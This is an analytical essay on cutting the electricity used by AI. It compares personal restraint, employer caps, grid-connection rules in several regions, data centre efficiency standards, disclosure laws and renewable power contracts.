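Chatbot companies set a default whenever they choose which model answers a question, as OpenAI does with GPT-5's automatic switching. In a 2026 experiment on software that uses language models, researchers compared several ways to save energy, and most of the effective ones made answers unacceptably less accurate. The exception was a program that estimated each prompt's complexity and sent it to a small or a large model accordingly, which saved a lot of energy without substantially harming quality.

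When a provider routes questions to models automatically, users don't need to know which model is efficient, as they would if they chose for themselves. An unlabeled answer also can't disappoint them merely because a label led them to expect less. Providers save money when a smaller model does the work. But a provider competing on quality has a reason to send more questions to a reasoning model, which can raise energy use, and few users would notice a switch to either kind of model.

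Employers have more control over the most energy-intensive uses. The price-comparison company Uswitch estimates that British workers send about 22 million prompts every working day (Kobie 2026, *How much electricity are your workers chewing through with AI*). If each prompt used 1 Wh, a generous assumption, the total would be 5.5 GWh a year. About 5,000 people using agents as heavily as Zeke Hausfather did in the Skeptical Science logs would use the same amount.

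A company that wants to save electricity would therefore do better to limit agents than to discourage chat. Spending limits do this almost automatically, because agents usually cost money for each token while chat often comes with a flat subscription. At roughly 75 Wh per dollar, the rate implied by Couch's records, a cap that lowered one programmer's use by $10 a day would save about 190 kWh over 250 working days, about as much as 190 ordinary chat users would save by quitting altogether. Programmers might switch to cheaper models instead of running fewer tasks, which would also save energy as long as prices roughly follow energy use.

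A cap on AI use limits even people who don't care about the climate, and it lasts until someone changes it. It can also stop useful work, and a manager who sets it for financial reasons will probably raise it as prices fall. Persuading an employer to send routine agent work to small models could save much more energy than giving up a personal chatbot.

### Restraint as a signal

Some people give up AI partly to influence companies and governments. If that worked, it could save much more energy than their own queries use. But someone who quietly stops using a free chatbot sends a very weak signal, because the company can't distinguish a protest from lost interest. Even ten million people leaving in one month would look like a slowdown in growth.

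A public boycott is easier to notice than private cutbacks. Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examined American corporate boycotts between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott received a lot of media attention. By that standard, a few thousand people who cancel subscriptions together and explain why could have more influence than a million who each ask fewer questions. AI companies that need outside investors may be especially sensitive to bad publicity, but none of the studies above tested whether a boycott over energy would change what these companies build.

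Like Masley and Belshaw, the researcher Marlen Komorowski objects to the focus on individual use. Online Journalism Blog's *How to reduce the environmental impact of using AI* (2025) quotes her comparing this focus with the "carbon footprint" calculator that the oil company BP popularised, which implied that climate change results from personal choices. She also argues that past alarm about data centres and Bitcoin sometimes spurred improvements, which is a point in favour of public criticism even if counting one's own prompts achieves little.

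Small personal acts could also weaken support for stronger measures. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019). Across six experiments, people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a policy that enrolled households in green electricity by default. The researchers suggest the easier policy gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Telling participants how little the green electricity policy would achieve, along with making the tax seem less costly, prevented the loss of support.

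Those experiments were about a policy, whereas giving up a chatbot is a personal choice that may instead make people think of themselves as environmentalists. Research on whether one green choice leads to others is mixed. Klesel and Messer cite evidence that electric car buyers tend to save energy in other ways, but also a study in which people who were environmentally careful at home felt entitled to fly on holiday. Brodeur and colleagues found that reading about AI's harms lowered intended use and raised support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points. They didn't test whether actually cutting back changes support for regulation.

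During a drought in England in August 2025, the government's National Drought Group told people to delete old emails and pictures because data centres need water for cooling. The advice was badly proportioned, since a stored email needs almost no computing and the drives that hold it keep running after someone deletes it. The same list advised fixing leaking toilets, which can each waste 200 to 400 litres of water a day. Skipping a chatbot question does avoid some computation, but advice that groups it with skipping video generation or agent runs also treats very different savings as similar.

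Hagmann and colleagues' result suggests that it would help to tell people how much energy each action saves. A campaign that asks users to skip "thank you" without giving the figure risks persuading them that they have done their part. Comparing the energy used by a "thank you" with that used by a video clip would at least direct their effort to the actions that save more. People who want to go further can support rules for data centres. Labow (2026) reports in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* that the American public already supports regulating their development and worries about their effects on electricity prices, power cuts and water.

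## Grid connections, siting rules and electricity tariffs

Regulators and utilities can decide whether a data centre gets electricity, which no user can. Before a large data centre opens, the grid operator studies whether power stations and lines can supply it, the developer signs a contract, and the operator gives permission to switch on. Since 2019, authorities in several places have tightened or suspended one of these steps, mostly to keep the supply reliable and to protect other customers from the cost of new lines. None of them set out to lower the world's electricity use, and whether they did depends on whether the companies they turned away dropped their projects, waited, built elsewhere or put up their own power stations.

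### Why connection queues overstate demand

Texas has the longest queue for grid connections. In December 2024, large users there were asking for 63 gigawatts (GW). By January 2026 the total had passed 230 GW, according to the IEA. The state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. By August the queue had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). If companies built all those data centres and ran them constantly, they would use about 3,700 TWh a year, nearly as much as the whole United States used in 2023.

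The industry couldn't supply enough computers to use all the grid capacity requested. The IEA expects companies to add around 20 GW of AI servers a year worldwide by 2030. At that rate, the Texas requests alone would take all the world's new AI servers for about two decades, or somewhat less because cooling and ordinary servers would use some of the power.

Queues grow this long because a request costs little and a connection takes years. A developer that wants one 500-megawatt data centre can apply in five places and build wherever approval comes first, which adds 2,500 megawatts to the queues. Other developers apply before they have a customer or a loan. Texas's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), now makes some developers disclose similar requests they have made. In an August presentation, ERCOT (2026) reported that it had reviewed 290 of the required technical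 models and found only about 18% initially acceptable. This suggests that many projects were far from ready, though it doesn't prove that they were speculative.

Figures from the Government of Alberta's *Is Alberta's grid ready?* show the same mismatch in Alberta, and slides from the utility company AEP (2025) show it in central Ohio.

| | Requests (GW) | Record or recent peak demand, all customers (GW) |
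|---|---|---|
| Texas, August 2026 | 474 | 85.5 |
| Alberta, July 2026 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| AEP's Ohio territory, September 2025 | 38 | 10.5 |

A shorter queue is therefore weak evidence of lower electricity use. If the developer in the example withdraws four of its five applications because of a new fee, the queues shrink by 2 GW, but the company still builds its data centre.

### Ohio's minimum bills

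AEP Ohio, Ohio's largest utility, had a moratorium on new data centres until the summer of 2025 (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). In July 2025 the state regulator replaced it with a special tariff. A developer first pays a non-refundable fee for an engineering study. If it goes ahead, it reserves a set amount of power and pays for at least 85% of it for up to 12 years, even if it uses less, according to Energy Central's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*. It also pays a fee if it leaves early. A company that reserves 200 MW and uses only 120 MW pays for 170 MW.

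Developers dropped out at each stage. By September 2025, developers had paid for studies covering 13 GW of the 38 GW in the queue. By February 2026, they had signed contracts for 5.6 GW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks*.

AEP Ohio counts this as a success, since it can now plan for projects that have money behind them. Evans reports in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* that the Ohio Manufacturers' Association contends the utility's earlier figure of 30 GW was inflated from the beginning. The dispute has gone to the state's Supreme Court. On either account, most of the missing load was never likely to use electricity in Ohio. The Buckeye Institute, a think tank that opposes the tariff, is more concerned about real projects, and argues in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the rules encourage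 companies to bypass the grid and generate their own power. Settling the question would require knowing where each withdrawn developer went next, which the utility's totals don't show.

Even with the tariff, data centres have signed contracts for nearly 18 GW, including those from before the tariff. That is well above the combined peak demand of all AEP's Ohio customers, which has been 8 to 10.5 GW in recent years. At 85% of capacity, the 5.6 GW signed under the tariff would alone use about 42 TWh a year, more than 11 times the IEA's generous estimate for all the world's chatbot questions. The tariff evidently hasn't lowered AEP's expectations much. In May 2026, its chief executive still expected the power it needs nationwide to nearly double by 2030, according to WYSU's *AEP expects to double total power needed by 2030* (2026).

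The minimum bill gives data centre owners another reason to fill spare machines with other work, because an owner running below 85% of the contracted amount saves nothing on that part of the bill by cutting further. This incentive would also apply if users in Ohio asked fewer questions. The tariff can still serve its purpose of protecting households from paying for power lines that nobody uses.

### Ireland's limits around Dublin

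Ireland restricted connections earlier and for longer than Ohio. In November 2021, its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), directed grid operators to offer data centres connections only if consistent with the needs of the electricity system. Dublin, where most of the country's data centres are, was short of capacity. The CRU maintained that a moratorium was not appropriate, but the law firm William Fry describes the result as a de facto moratorium in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

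Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. The direction applied to new connection offers, so data centres that already had contracts could go on installing servers. Growth in their electricity use slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2024, and the restrictions probably explain part of that. But a company that couldn't build in Dublin could choose another European city, and Irish statistics don't count electricity used abroad.

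Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, announced a new grid connection policy in December 2025. For data centres above 10 MVA, roughly 10 MW, the criteria include location, new generation on or near the site that can run on demand, and new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of annual consumption, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). The generators must also supply homes and businesses, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). Grid operators had until the end of March 2026 to publish an application process.

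As of late 2026, Ireland admits new data centres that meet certain conditions instead of turning nearly all of them away. The conditions should ease the strain on Dublin's grid, and the renewable requirement may lower emissions. The conditions limit electricity use only by making data centres more expensive to build.

### Singapore's pause and its neighbour

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when data centres used around 7% of its electricity. It ended the pause in January 2022 and has since released capacity in small amounts to applicants who meet efficiency standards. Four operators received a total of about 80 MW in 2023. A second round, for at least 200 MW, opened in December 2025.

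Meanwhile, data centres spread quickly in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor had about 10 MW of capacity in 2021 and well over 1,000 MW in operation, under construction or planned by 2024. Land and power are cheaper there, so companies would surely have built some of this without the pause. But the timing suggests that much of the demand moved there from Singapore, and Johor is close enough to serve Singapore's users with almost no extra delay.

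Singapore limited its own electricity use, but the world's total probably changed very little. Emissions may have gone up, because Malaysia generates much of its power from coal, while Singapore generates nearly all of its power from gas.

### Alberta: from a cap to "bring your own generation"

In June 2025, the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO) made 1.2 GW of grid capacity available to developers, who were asking for 16 GW. According to AESO's *Large Load Projects*, it soon gave 970 MW to one project and 230 MW to another, and moved all other requests to a second phase. The two projects could together use 10.5 TWh a year at full power. Despite the cap, requests still grew by more than 3 GW in the following year.

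Since June 2026, an Alberta regulation has given data centres that come with new generation priority for grid connections. A developer "tethers" a project to a new power station or battery able to supply the data centre's maximum demand. The data centre can't draw from the grid until its generator is connected, unless the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO) grants an exception. The regulation allows any kind of generation, but the AESO's draft rules accept only gas for now, according to *Alberta's BYOG Framework* (Kennedy, Ignasiak et al., 2026). The AESO says it will review that limit each time it takes applications.

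Potkins (2026), in *Alberta to free up a huge amount of power*, reported that Alberta's new rules would offer 1.6 GW, more than the original cap, to users who agree to build their own power sources. MacPherson, in *Temporary Grid Power for Data Centres Will Raise Electricity Bills*, reported that Meta plans a 1 GW data centre north of Edmonton and that the announcement followed approval of a 1.8 GW gas plant to serve it.

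Alberta's cap held back connections for about a year. But it only limited how much power data centres could take from the existing grid, and a developer that pays for a gas plant can now exceed it. The province's total electricity use and emissions will then rise, even if the grid stays as reliable as before.

In December 2026, the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO) was planning to file a proposal in January 2027 to extend its generation and reliability requirements to data centres on local distribution networks, according to Calgary Dispatch's *AESO plans new power rules for data centres on Alberta’s local grids* (2026).

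### Texas: batches and an audit

Texas has combined a law, a new way of studying connection requests and an emergency pause. Senate Bill 6 required the state's utility commission to set connection standards for users of 75 MW or more. The commission's draft, published in March 2026, would require these users to make large financial commitments and disclose information, partly to reduce the risk of building power lines for data centres that never arrive, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*.

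In June, the commission approved the new study method. ERCOT used to assess each request alone, but any large project could invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it, which then had to be redone. It will now assess projects in groups and allocate only as much power as the transmission grid can support (ERCOT, 2026). A project in the first group, Batch Zero, may get all the power it asked for, part of it, or none until a later batch. Developers must then provide financial security and prove that they control a site, by a deadline planned for mid-2027.

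Governor Greg Abbott interrupted this process on 3 August 2026 by ordering an audit of data centres' use of energy, water and public money. ERCOT stopped giving permission to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Seventeen projects had passed every other step, and together they would eventually draw 6.6 GW, or 58 TWh a year at full power. Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that the energy research firm BloombergNEF warned the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centre load.

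ERCOT planned to deliver its findings on 10 December, a week before the commission's next meeting, so a decision on the pause on large connections was near at the start of that month. State environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data centre permits by mid-November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026).

A pause of a few months saves little electricity. The 17 projects would have grown to full size over about five years, so the pause affected only the beginning of that growth, and an owner with space elsewhere could use its chips there. Batch Zero could matter more, because it may leave some projects without their full allocation for years. Even so, ERCOT offers developers ways around a shortage of transmission capacity. They can build generation on site, which reduces what they need from the grid, or connect before new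 lines are ready if they let ERCOT reduce their power when the local grid is strained.

### Voters and county boards

Residents have stopped projects that utilities were willing to supply. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted 20 American projects worth $98 billion that opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. At the IEA's cost of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, that money would pay for 2 to 2.5 GW of equipped data centres, which could use 17 to 21 TWh a year. If the announced values cover only the buildings, the capacity would be several times larger.

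On the lower figure, if companies never built a fifth of this capacity anywhere, the saving would be about as large as if everyone in the world gave up chatbot questions. The count doesn't show that local opposition saves far more energy than personal restraint, because it includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones, and a developer that loses one site usually looks for another.

The campaigns have spread since then. CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction on ballots in ten states on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, had already voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

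A few thousand voters can therefore affect more electricity use than any plausible number of people cutting back on chat. A single 500 MW data centre running constantly uses 4.4 TWh a year, more than the IEA's total for all chatbot questions. The voters' decision binds only their own town or county, though, and another may want the tax revenue. Refusals in many places at once are harder for developers to avoid, because they reduce the already scarce supply of sites with both power and permission.

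Higher levels of government can also overrule local ones. In Alberta, a bill introduced in November 2026 would move authority over data centre approvals from municipalities to the province, and it leaves out almost all the specific protections that provincial leaders had promised (MacPherson, 2026, *Alberta's ‘Raise the Bar’ Data Centre Promises Missing from New Bill*). The province has separately proposed keeping data centres at least 600 metres from homes and limiting their use of farmland, with exceptions for some projects already under way (Friesen, 2026, *Alberta proposes new limits on where data centres can go*).

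### Where the refused load goes

While the shortage of memory chips limits how many AI servers the industry can make, refusing a site mostly changes where those servers run. Servers cost far more than the electricity they use, so a company that can't install them in Dublin or Ohio has a strong reason to install them elsewhere. Local limits would reduce AI's worldwide electricity use only if sites with power became scarcer than chips. This could happen if enough places restricted connections at the same time, or after 2027 if the chip shortage eases faster than grids expand.

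Besides moving abroad, developers can avoid a rule by building just below the size at which it applies. The AESO noticed more applications slightly under its 75 MW threshold, and Alberta's regulation now lets it treat neighbouring or jointly owned facilities as one. Ohio's tariff exempts future data centres under 25 MW. The Texas pause didn't apply to data centres between 25 and 75 MW, and in April 2026 utilities there listed 157 data centres and cryptocurrency mines in that range, with a total demand of 8.8 GW. Most of those projects weren't designed to avoid the pause, which came four months later, but they show how much load a size threshold can miss.

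Some companies leave the grid, at least partly, by building a gas plant beside the data centre. The Buckeye Institute, which opposes the tariff and so has an interest in the comparison, says an on-site turbine can start running in 12 to 18 months, while connecting to AEP's grid can take four to five years. Grid delays of that length are common. A company racing to deploy AI may accept a higher price per unit of electricity to start several years sooner.

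On-site gas plants for data centres could reach 15 to 27 GW by 2030. Running constantly, they would generate 131 to 237 TWh a year, or about 14 to 25% of the electricity the IEA expects all data centres to use that year. Actual output would be lower because owners keep some of this capacity in reserve. When a rule pushes a data centre from the grid to its own turbines, the data centre still uses as much electricity as before. The turbines may also cause more local pollution, as they did in Memphis.

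Restrictions make data centres slower and more expensive to build, and some marginal projects must fail as a result. By the earlier supply and demand reasoning, higher building costs should eventually raise the price of AI and lower its use. The cases above include no measurement of that effect. Ireland's slowing growth is the best sign of it within one country, and Singapore's experience shows how much of the lost growth can reappear across a border.

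### Cutting power for a few hours

Grid operators have to build for the busiest hours of the year, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that draws less from the grid during those hours can connect without new power stations or lines. It can do this by delaying work such as training, moving queries to another region, or running on batteries or backup generators. Texas offers quicker grid access in return for this flexibility. Alberta expects to include it in connection agreements, because a data centre in the middle of a major computing job can't switch off without cost and might not volunteer to do so during a cold snap.

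Ostrovsky reports an estimate that cutting data centres' electricity use by 0.25% would free 76 GW on the American grid. This saves very little electricity, since it is equivalent to switching the data centres off completely for 22 hours a year. If companies filled all 76 GW with data centres, they would use about 660 TWh a year even after the cuts, more than the 485 TWh that all the world's data centres used in 2025.

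Data centres couldn't soon fill the grid capacity that flexible operation frees up, because there aren't enough chips. But flexible operation removes one of the main obstacles to connecting more data centres, so it tends to raise total electricity use while reducing strain on the grid. It can still be good policy. New lines are expensive for everyone, and if data centres are going to be built anyway, briefly cutting their power use at peak hours may spare a region from building gas plants that would run for only a few days a year.

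## Efficiency standards, disclosure rules and purchasing

Limits on grid connections mostly change where companies put their computers. Other measures affect how much electricity those computers need or where it comes from. Governments can set efficiency standards and require companies to report their energy use, and large customers can choose which power and AI services they buy.

### The most a PUE limit can save

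Most standards limit PUE, because operators can measure it with ordinary meters and regulators don't have to judge how useful the computing is. By the IEA's figures, lowering a site's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 saves a quarter of its electricity. Going from 1.2 to 1.1, a level the best sites have nearly reached, saves 8% of what remains, and after that little overhead is left to remove.

For a rough estimate of the worldwide savings, suppose that half of the 485 TWh data centres used in 2025 went to sites with a PUE of 1.6 and half to sites at 1.2. Bringing the less efficient half down to 1.2 would save about 61 TWh a year, slightly less than the 69 TWh by which consumption grew in 2025. AI-focused data centres are mostly new and have less overhead to cut. If they averaged 1.2, reaching 1.1 would save about 12 TWh a year, more than three times the IEA's estimate for all the world's chatbot questions.

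That saving would also come slowly. Retrofitting a cooling system is difficult and expensive, so a limit on new buildings changes the average only as fast as companies build new sites and close old ones.

PUE also doesn't measure how efficiently the computers themselves use electricity. Suppose a site's computers draw 100 megawatts and its overhead draws 20, for a PUE of 1.2. The operator installs servers that do the same work with 80 megawatts, but overhead falls only to 18 because some equipment draws the same power whatever the load. The site now uses 18% less electricity, but its PUE has risen to 1.225, which would violate a limit of 1.2.

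### The EU's label, and standards still to come

Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use to a European database. Operators first reported in September 2024 and now report annually. The European Commission published an analysis of the first round in July 2025 and runs a public dashboard that shows only aggregated data. Operators have resisted more detailed publication. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* notes that the confidentiality and commercial sensitivity of the data have already caused problems.

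The European Commission adopted a rating scheme for individual data centres on 21 September 2026, giving the European Parliament and the Council two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The label resembles those on European refrigerators. The July draft gave grades from A, for a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.15 or lower, to G, for a PUE above 1.9, with a separate grade for water, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). The database would generate the labels automatically from August 2027.

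The law firm describes the label as mandatory for sites of 500 kilowatts or more, but Burtscher (2026) calls its use voluntary in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, an article critical of the German government's policy. If use is voluntary, operators of inefficient sites have little reason to display a bad grade.

Industry groups have criticised the scheme for different reasons. Uptime Intelligence, in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), complains that the label doesn't address the efficiency of the computing equipment, the weakness in the example above. CCIA presents the technology industry's objection in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026). Geography does affect the grade, since a site in Finland can cool its servers with outside air for much more of the year than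 one in Spain. But if the concern is total electricity use, the label is right to reflect this difference, because cooling takes more power in a hot place.

The EU's data centre label sets no minimum standard. The European Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The supporting study runs for 24 months from early 2026 and will finish after the proposal is due. The Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a law, so binding limits are unlikely before 2029. By then companies will have built many of the data centres needed for the EU's planned tripling of capacity.

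### Germany's limits

Germany's 2023 Energy Efficiency Act sets binding limits for data centres. New ones must have a PUE of at most 1.2 from July 2026, while existing ones must reach 1.5 by 2027 and 1.3 later, according to Greenpeace. New sites must also pass on a share of their waste heat, rising to 20% from July 2028.

The best estimate of the act's effect comes from a report for the economy ministry, cited by LobbyControl, a German group that monitors corporate lobbying. The report projected that German data centres would use about 2.5 TWh more in 2030 without the act. That is about two thirds of the IEA's figure for all chatbot questions worldwide, but it is small beside the expected growth in their electricity use. They use roughly 20 TWh a year, and the government wants their computing capacity to more than double by 2030. If their electricity use doubled too, the act would reduce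 it by about 6%.

In June 2026 the German cabinet approved an amendment that loosens the rules, with higher PUE limits, longer deadlines and a higher size threshold (Langer, 2026, *EnefG Amendment Eases Data Center Efficiency Rules*). An April draft raised that threshold from 300 kilowatts of connected power to 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, which the data centre association GDA (2026) welcomed because it matches the EU's threshold. Operators would also get more time to switch to renewable power, and the opposition called the plan a step backwards (Tageblatt, 2026, *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren*). Experts were divided before a parliamentary hearing in October (Oder, 2026, *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz*). Burtscher expected the Bundestag to pass the weaker law in November.

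A public register that Germany opened in August 2026 gives some evidence on whether the original limits were realistic. According to the country's environment agency, just over a third of data centres already met the future PUE requirements, while another third of those that reported individually had a PUE above 1.5. On these figures, the limits are achievable but would force many operators to improve. However, only 319 sites reported under their own names and 166 anonymously, out of an estimated 2,000. Burtscher treats all 2,000 as obliged to report, which probably exaggerates the shortfall in reporting, because the estimate includes sites down to 100 kilowatts and the act starts at 300. The sites that reported may well be better run than the rest.

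In its press release *Studie*, the environmental group Umweltinstitut München cites Fraunhofer ISI research to argue that the looser standards could greatly increase data centres' electricity demand. A looser PUE limit alone could hardly have that effect, since raising a new site's limit from 1.2 to 1.3, for example, would let it use 8% more electricity for the same computing. The number of data centres Germany builds will matter far more.

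### China's rules on buildings and chips

China's government has tried to regulate data centres' chips as well as their buildings. A July 2024 action plan from the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, and other authorities called for an average PUE below 1.5 by the end of 2025. New large data centres were to reach 1.25, or 1.2 in designated national computing hubs.

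The planning agency also advised companies to use chips that met an efficiency threshold in new and expanded data centres. The Financial Times reported in March 2025 that the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export controls, missed the threshold. The authorities had not enforced the rule strictly, and Chinese companies were still buying the chip.

Later that year, the goal of replacing foreign chips conflicted with efficiency. In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that Chinese chips needed 30 to 50% more electricity than the H20 to produce as many tokens. After companies complained about the cost, some local governments cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. Those subsidies weaken the incentive to save electricity at the sites that need the most. A chip standard could in principle save more than a PUE limit, because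 it covers the part of the load that PUE leaves out. It would do so only if a government put efficiency ahead of its other aims for the chip industry.

### What operators can save on computing

The computers offer much larger savings than the buildings. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that operators could cut the energy of a query 8- to 20-fold with methods that are already in use or close to it. They collected published results for three kinds of improvement and ran their simulation again with each one separately:

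| Improvement | Range of gains | Median energy of an ordinary query (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 0.31 |
| Hardware and buildings | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 0.16 |
| Serving software | 1.5 to 5 times | 0.11 |
| Models | 1.5 to 10 times | 0.08 |

Developers can make models more efficient by training a small model to imitate a large one, which has cut energy use 5- to 10-fold, and by storing numbers with fewer bits. Serving software can process prompts on one set of chips and generate answers on another, so each set does the work it suits. It can also send easy questions to small models. In one test, this routing kept 97% of answer quality at a quarter to half of the cost.

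The improvements multiply when an operator adopts them together. A cautious combination of 1.5 times from hardware, 2 from software and 2.5 from models gives about 8 times. A more optimistic one of 2, 2.5 and 4 gives 20 times. Multiplying the highest figures would give 125 times, but the team didn't do this because the methods overlap and some can't be used together.

Companies have strong financial reasons to make most of these savings without any rule, because better software spreads the cost of the chips over more tokens. But electricity is only about a tenth of an operator's costs, so lowering the PUE from 1.2 to 1.1 saves less than 1% overall. A standard for buildings would therefore require improvements that companies have little financial reason to make, while a standard for efficient serving software would mostly require what they already want to do.

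Providers have a weaker financial incentive to choose a model no bigger than the task requires, because they also compete on quality. Oviedo and colleagues point out that many tasks gain little from the most energy-intensive models.

Efficiency savings don't always lower electricity use, even before cheaper AI attracts more customers. Power management, a hardware improvement, limits how much electricity each server draws at peak times, which can let a company fit up to 30% more servers into an existing site. The company gets more computing from the same grid connection, and the site's electricity use stays the same or rises.

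### What AI developers have to disclose

Besides its rules for data centre buildings, the EU regulates the developers of models through the AI Act. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation that includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission's AI Office can ask to see this documentation, but the public has no right to see it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. Developers of free, open models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

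The Commission's voluntary code of practice includes a form for this documentation, on which model providers report the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours. For inference, they report only how many calculations a model needs for a benchmark task, because the energy also depends on hardware and batch sizes, which vary between services. That is a reasonable way to describe a model, but it leaves out the electricity a service uses to answer its customers, which is the most important figure here.

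Neither law fills that gap. A data centre operator reports a building's total consumption, which may include several companies' chatbots along with video streaming and ordinary websites. A model developer reports on a model that may run in dozens of buildings belonging to other companies. No one has to report how much electricity ChatGPT or Claude Code uses in a year, or how that total divides among chat, agents and video. The IEA argues that knowing the full mix would help energy planners anticipate demand much more reliably. It would also show how much of AI's electricity use individuals could affect, on which current estimates differ several-fold.

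The data that companies report could be more reliable, since a grade on the EU label depends largely, for now, on what the operator submits. Under Linklaters' reading of the July draft, the Commission must review the label by the end of 2028 and consider whether to audit or certify some of the reported figures and whether to add indicators for computing equipment.

### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

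Studies of other industries suggest that mandatory reporting can reduce energy use or emissions by several per cent. *Estimating energy savings from benchmarking policies in New York City* (Meng, Hsu and Han, 2017) studied a rule that makes owners of large buildings report their energy use, which the city then publishes. Energy use per square foot was 6% lower after three years and 14% lower after four. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that British companies cut their emissions by about 8% compared with similar firms after the government made them report their emissions.

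The Brussels Times reports a projection that EU data centres could use over 3% of the bloc's electricity by 2030, or at least 80 TWh a year. If they responded as strongly as the British companies, they would cut that use by 8%, saving more than 6 TWh a year.

Data centres may well respond less to disclosure than office buildings do. An office owner who learns that a neighbour's building uses half as much energy may find cheap savings in heating and lighting. The largest data centre companies already watch their energy use closely, and their PUE is close to the minimum. Smaller operators and companies that run their own server rooms have more to learn from a comparison, but many fall below the 500-kilowatt threshold.

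Disclosure rules can also move pollution from one site to another. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied American power plants that had to report their greenhouse gases. The plants cut emissions per unit of electricity by 7%, but companies that owned both reporting and exempt plants moved some emissions to the exempt ones. An AI company could do the same more easily than a power company by sending its least efficient work to sites outside the EU.

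The New York and power plant studies measured energy or emissions per unit, and PUE is also a ratio. A data centre can improve its grade every year even as its electricity use rises, so a label that shows only ratios puts little pressure on a company to grow more slowly.

### Buying cleaner power

When a technology company says its data centres run on renewable energy, it usually means it has bought the output of wind and solar farms. Most large buyers use power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts directly with a generator. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate renewable contracts in 2025, according to the IEA. Contracts for data centres that year covered more than 40 TWh. The agency projects that by 2027 such contracts will cover an amount equal to half of the electricity commercial data centres use, up from less than 20% in 2021.

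These contracts change where electricity comes from much more than how much a data centre uses. A server draws the same power whether or not its owner has paid for a solar farm. In most cases the solar farm doesn't supply the server directly. It feeds the grid at certain times, while the data centre draws from the grid somewhere else, around the clock.

Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 megawatts, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Its owner contracts a solar farm that produces 400 megawatts for six hours a day, also 2,400 megawatt-hours. The annual totals match, so the company can claim 100% renewable power. But the data centre uses only 600 megawatt-hours during the six sunny hours, so on an hourly basis the solar farm covers only 25% of its use. For the other 18 hours, the data centre relies on other power plants, often gas or coal.

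Other customers use the surplus at midday, and some gas plants run less. But as more companies buy solar power, there is less gas generation left to displace at midday, and the plants that serve data centres at night keep burning fuel. Some companies are therefore moving to hourly matching, in which clean generation has to cover consumption in every hour. Google and Microsoft aim to achieve this by 2030. Buyers usually need batteries, hydropower, nuclear or geothermal power to fill the gaps left by wind and solar. The IEA finds that matching up to 80% of hourly demand with wind, solar and batteries costs about as much as annual matching, while getting close to 100% costs more.

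Hourly matching is a better guide to emissions, but it doesn't reduce consumption either. It may raise consumption slightly, because batteries lose some of the energy they store.

Contracts also differ in whether they add any clean power. Microsoft's agreement with the power company Constellation pays for restarting an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, planned for 2027. Without a buyer, that reactor would probably have stayed shut. Amazon's agreement for up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, also in Pennsylvania, buys electricity from a plant that was already running, so other customers must get theirs elsewhere. The EU label would partly show this difference. In the July draft, a basic indicator accepts certificates from any connected electricity market without matching the time of use. A separate, stricter indicator counts only new plants and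 requires their output to match the time of use.

Even with all these contracts, the IEA expects renewables to supply just over a third of data centres' electricity in 2030, about 360 TWh, and natural gas to supply around 340 TWh, more than twice as much as now. People who want to lower the emissions from their own AI use have some reason to prefer a provider that buys new clean power and matches it to its electricity use hour by hour, but that choice does almost nothing to reduce how much electricity AI uses.

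### Buying AI services

A government department or a large company buys AI for thousands of people, so it can set terms that an individual can't. It could require a supplier to report the energy used per task, or to make a small model the default. No large public buyer seems to have made either requirement a general condition of its AI contracts.

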